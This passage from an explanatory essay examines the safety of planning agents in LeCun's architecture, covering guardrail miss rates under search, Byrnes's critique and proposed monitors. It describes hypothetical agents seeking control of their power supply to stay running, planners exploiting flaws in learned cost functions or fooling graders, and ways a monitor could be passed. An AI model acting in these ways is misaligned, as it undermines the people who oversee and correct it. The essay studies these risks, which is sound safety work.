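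If a guardrail only adds to the cost, the planner can also violate it when doing so lowers the task cost by more than the penalty. If colliding with a chair adds 5 to the cost and the shorter route lowers the task cost by 6, the planner hits the chair. A hard constraint avoids this by rejecting every plan with $G(\hat z_t) > 0$, however much the plan would lower the task cost. The configurator in LeCun's 2022 paper can also adjust the weights of the intrinsic cost terms, so a guardrail's weight could fall to almost nothing while its function stays fixed. His design would have to exempt guardrails from this adjustment.

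### Nine plans in 9,000

Suppose a planner uses a guardrail as a hard constraint and searches as LeWorldModel does on Push-T, trying 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds. If a tenth of the 9,000 plans are unsafe and the guardrail misses 1% of those, it rejects 891 unsafe plans and lets 9 through. The planner then chooses one of those 9 if it has the lowest task cost among the remaining plans. This assumes that the candidates are independent and the guardrail's misses are random.

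How often the planner picks an unsafe plan depends on whether unsafe plans tend to score better on the task than the rest. If they score no better, it picks one of the nine in only about one search in 900. But unsafe plans are often more efficient, as when the shortest route crosses the place where the child is playing. The figures in the table hold if task scores follow a normal distribution and unsafe plans score higher on average by the number of standard deviations in the left column.

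| Average task advantage of unsafe plans | Unsafe plan wins, no guardrail | Unsafe plan wins, guardrail misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 82% | 3% |
| 2 | over 99% | 31% |
| 3 | over 99% | 85% |

The guardrail helps a great deal in the first three rows, but in the third row the agent still acts unsafely almost a third of the time. Reducing that to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that a guardrail's miss rate is that low, testers would have to give it about 10,000 unsafe plans and see no misses. The plans would have to come from the planner's own search, because a network can rank recorded plans fairly well but searched plans no better than chance, as Liu and colleagues found in their maze.

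Real candidate plans are not independent, which changes the pattern of failures. Suppose the 9,000 plans form 90 groups of 100 near-copies, 9 of the groups are unsafe, and the guardrail accepts or rejects each group as a whole. The chance that any unsafe plan gets through is then only $1 - 0.99^9 \approx 9\%$, compared with nearly 100% for independent plans. But if one unsafe plan gets through, so do its 99 near-copies, and if they score well, CEM will refit its distribution around them. The error may also recur whenever the agent faces the same situation.

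Correlation may be one reason why, in the experiment of Khattar and colleagues, 15 times as many candidates led to only 1.7 times as many unsafe choices that the simulator had approved. Their simulator was not a learned guardrail, but their measurement is the closest to the example among the experiments described so far.

Small risks per plan also add up. When unsafe plans have no task advantage, the agent picks one in about 0.11% of searches. If it plans 1,000 times and the searches are independent, the chance that it never picks an unsafe plan is $0.9989^{1000} \approx 33\%$. LeCun uses the same formula for language models, with words in place of plans.

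### What should the cost contain?

A guardrail that detects everything it was built to detect can still fail if it was built to detect the wrong thing. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable or considerate toward people. LeCun's 2022 paper gives only a few sentences of suggestions for writing one.

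Some of these suggested drives serve the agent itself, such as avoiding "hunger" (a low battery) and "pain", or satisfying curiosity. Byrnes points out that an agent with a battery drive has a reason to control its own power supply if it predicts that people might not recharge it. This is an example of what alignment researchers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and resist changes to its goals. Deleting the three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a goal like designing a better solar cell produces the same incentives.

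LeCun replies to such worries that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate, even in humans, and that people will design the agents' goals and guardrails. Byrnes's argument doesn't require such a desire, because the planner would seek control of the charger only to lower its predicted battery cost. The argument does require a world model that can predict what people will do and a search that looks far ahead. The planners in the experiments so far push blocks and cross simulated rooms over a few dozen steps, so this part of the argument is an extrapolation.

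LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's company rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes works out how engineers might build them. People would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is near humans, whether the humans are joyful, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted sum of these ratings, and the engineers would freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they thank it. Every positive rating is 10 and nobody is in pain. This is a poor cost in the sense used earlier for learned costs, because the scene would get good ratings from the human labelers even if the network made no errors.

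His other two objections concern exploitation. The frozen network will have to rate scenes unlike any people labelled, and the critic will have to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. In both cases the agent's own search looks for the inputs that score best. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that enjoys videos of happy people, starts editing its own, and finds that certain textures make a video score extremely well because they are adversarial examples for a network inside the agent. He adds that an agent able to invent new technology would have far stranger plans to choose from. The experiments on small planners support the mechanism, but they can't show how often it would produce plans like these.

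Some readers of Byrnes's post replied that the intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, not raw video. Byrnes accepts that this might make the network's task easier, but he doubts that it removes the problem. The labels may also become harder to assign, because a latent state could reflect how the agent represents a scene as well as what is in it. He also asks how the cost can stay fixed while the encoder keeps learning. If a guardrail computes the distance to the nearest person from certain numbers in the latent vector, further training could change what those numbers mean. Engineers could freeze the encoder, but that would limit what the agent can learn. They could instead refit the guardrail after each update, but then it would no longer be immutable.

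Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing plans that leave the training distribution, but he expects the obvious versions to severely limit an agent's ability to learn and do research. The experiments on conservative planning showed a milder form of this problem: methods that stayed near the recorded behaviour barely improved on it.

Much of the disagreement is about the order of work. LeCun wants to solve alignment through trial and error in sandboxes, and he compares this to law-making, in which societies already design objectives for companies and other superhuman entities. Byrnes compares it to engineering a new intelligent species, and he thinks researchers should halt everything else until they know how to make that species care about people. He worries that they may otherwise publish a way to build capable agents years before anyone knows how to build safe ones. Trial and error is a good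 plan if early failures are visible and recoverable, as they are for a robot arm in a laboratory. It is much riskier if the first serious failure involves an agent that people can't switch off. None of the experiments on planners provides evidence about which case is more likely.

### Does the agent have to take the highest-scoring plan?

Some alignment researchers go further and object to any agent in which one part proposes plans, another part grades them, and the agent picks the plan with the highest grade. Such an agent gains as much from a plan that fools the grader as from a good one. Replacing the grader with a simulation of a wise person doesn't help, because the search would then look for the plans that most reliably mislead that person. Since nobody knows how to build a grader that withstands a strong search, these researchers advise against the design itself, which LeCun's architecture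 uses.

Limiting an agent's search saves its designers the effort of repeatedly hardening the cost function against its own planner, but agents that search harder could outcompete it. The experiments partly support both points. On Wall, CEM did better after 11 rounds than after 30, so the agent that searched less would win there. On Push-T, a search with four times as many candidates solved more problems.

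Another objection is that an agent could generate only plans like those that have worked before, and use its grader to choose among a few of them. The grader would then have to be right only about fairly ordinary plans. This is similar to a quantilizer and has the same weakness if the agent relies too heavily on the grades, as Bakshi and Bose's planner did.

A third objection is that an agent that judges predicted states of the world by its present goals should reject tricks that would only make it believe it had met them, as people do. Someone who wants a million dollars can imagine a trick that would make them believe they had it, but they don't carry it out because they can see that it wouldn't get them the money. Whether LeCun's agents would also reject such tricks depends on what the latent state contains. In principle, holding a photograph of the finished puzzle in front of the camera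 could bring LeWorldModel as close to its goal image as finishing the puzzle would. The planner would avoid this trick only if the encoder and the goal distinguished the block from a picture of it. Current planners can't carry out such a trick, because their actions only move a dot, an arm or a block.

### Are separate modules easier to make safe?

One advantage of LeCun's architecture over a single large network is that engineers know which module predicts and which one evaluates. An agent that plans explicitly also leaves an explanation of each action, namely the low-cost state it predicted the action would lead to. Despite his criticism, Byrnes considers it important that the world model and the critic are separate and that we know how each learns. One reader of his post doubted that the separation is so clean, because a critic may learn to do some planning and a world model may absorb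 information about values.

If this architecture becomes dominant, safety work might resemble safety work on self-driving cars. Engineers can debug a car's components one at a time, but they also need continuous testing and redundancy because the components interact and roads vary. On this view, whether a deployment ends in catastrophe depends more on the safeguards around the agent than on its motives. Critics reply that a cost function over learned vectors may be as hard to interpret as any other network, and that the agent's motives matter most once it is capable enough to work around the safeguards.

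One reader who replied to Byrnes proposed repairing the design by training separate networks to translate latent states into text that people can check. The same reader suggests that the world model need not be completely fixed. If its higher levels change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, then the guardrails, the translation networks and people's understanding of the system can keep up. That would be much slower than the current pace of AI releases, so a developer who followed the advice would probably fall behind competitors.

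The same reader suggests an *altruism controller*, a monitor that records how much of a plan's appeal comes from the social terms in the cost and how much from instrumental ones such as power and resources. Suppose plan A has a total cost 4 lower than plan B's, because its battery term is 6 lower while its term for people's comfort is 2 higher. The controller would flag plan A for review at a higher level of planning. It would not flag small movements chosen to save power, which is a reasonable motive at that scale, but a whole day's schedule should depend mostly on its effects on people.

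This monitor provides information that the total cost doesn't show. However, it relies on the same learned terms, so if the comfort term underestimates a plan's harm by 10, the plan looks altruistic and passes. The proposal also calls for critics that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, psychology or scientific reasoning. Nobody has said how to write such a critic, even one that only has to agree with a single person's opinions. The proposal's defenders admit that the modified design is not provably safe, but say the same is true of training a language model on human feedback.

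### Limits that need no learned model

The best case for safety by design rests on constraints outside the learned parts. A motor controller can cap the current in a robot's joints, so that the arm can't press harder than a set force whatever the planner proposes. Simple controllers can also come with proofs. A car that brakes at $b$ metres per second squared, with an obstacle $d$ metres ahead, can stop in time if

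$$v \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,b\,d}$$

With $b = 6$ and $d = 30$, the limit is 19 metres per second. A controller that brakes whenever the car exceeds this limit will prevent the collision if the obstacle stays still, the brakes work at once and the measured distance is right. Radar can measure the distance without a neural network. More search doesn't weaken the limit, because the controller acts on the car's measured speed instead of a predicted state.

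Software agents can have similar limits. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* describes a blog post in which Garman argues that engineers should control outcomes regardless of what runs inside a system. He wants an agent to have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. His argument fits LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes and applies to language models as much as to planners.

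But such limits only prevent dangers that engineers can describe in terms of forces, speeds or permissions. They can stop a robot from pressing too hard on a patient, but not from giving the patient the wrong pill. A sequence of actions can also cause harm even if each action is allowed, which is why clipping did not stop the bad plans on Cube. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission.

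### Incompetence and harmful competence

When today's planners exploit errors in their learned components, they mostly look clumsy. A dot runs past its target, a drawer stays shut, or a simulated robot stumbles. An optimist can fairly say that these agents fail at their tasks and that none carries out an effective plan to do harm. A plan based on wrong dynamics usually doesn't work in the real world, which limits the damage to accidents such as spilling the hot pan.

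By contrast, if the world model is accurate but the guardrail wrongly approves a state, the plan succeeds at its task and also causes the harm. Better world models should reduce failures caused by wrong predictions, but they wouldn't correct the guardrail, and they would make the agent better at carrying out harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly approves. This follows from the design, but the experiments on small simulated tasks don't test it. The closest case is Bakshi and Bose's planner, which had accurate dynamics but a flawed reward model, and the only result was poor performance at the task.

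Planners have worked outside simulation, though only on modest tasks. The abstract that Language Log quotes describes V-JEPA 2-AC planning for robot arms in two laboratories, where it picked up and placed objects after training on less than 62 hours of robot video. The arms moved toward goal images, so their success is evidence about the world model and the measure of distance to the goal, but not about guardrails.

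Giving up planning wouldn't remove the problem either, because trained policies also exploit flawed models and rewards, as the Doom controller and the language models of Gao and colleagues did. Testers can examine a trained policy before anyone uses it, since its weights no longer change. A planner is harder to test in advance because it runs a new search in every situation. However, a separate program can inspect the planner's plan and forecast before the agent moves, and engineers can add a constraint without retraining the whole agent.
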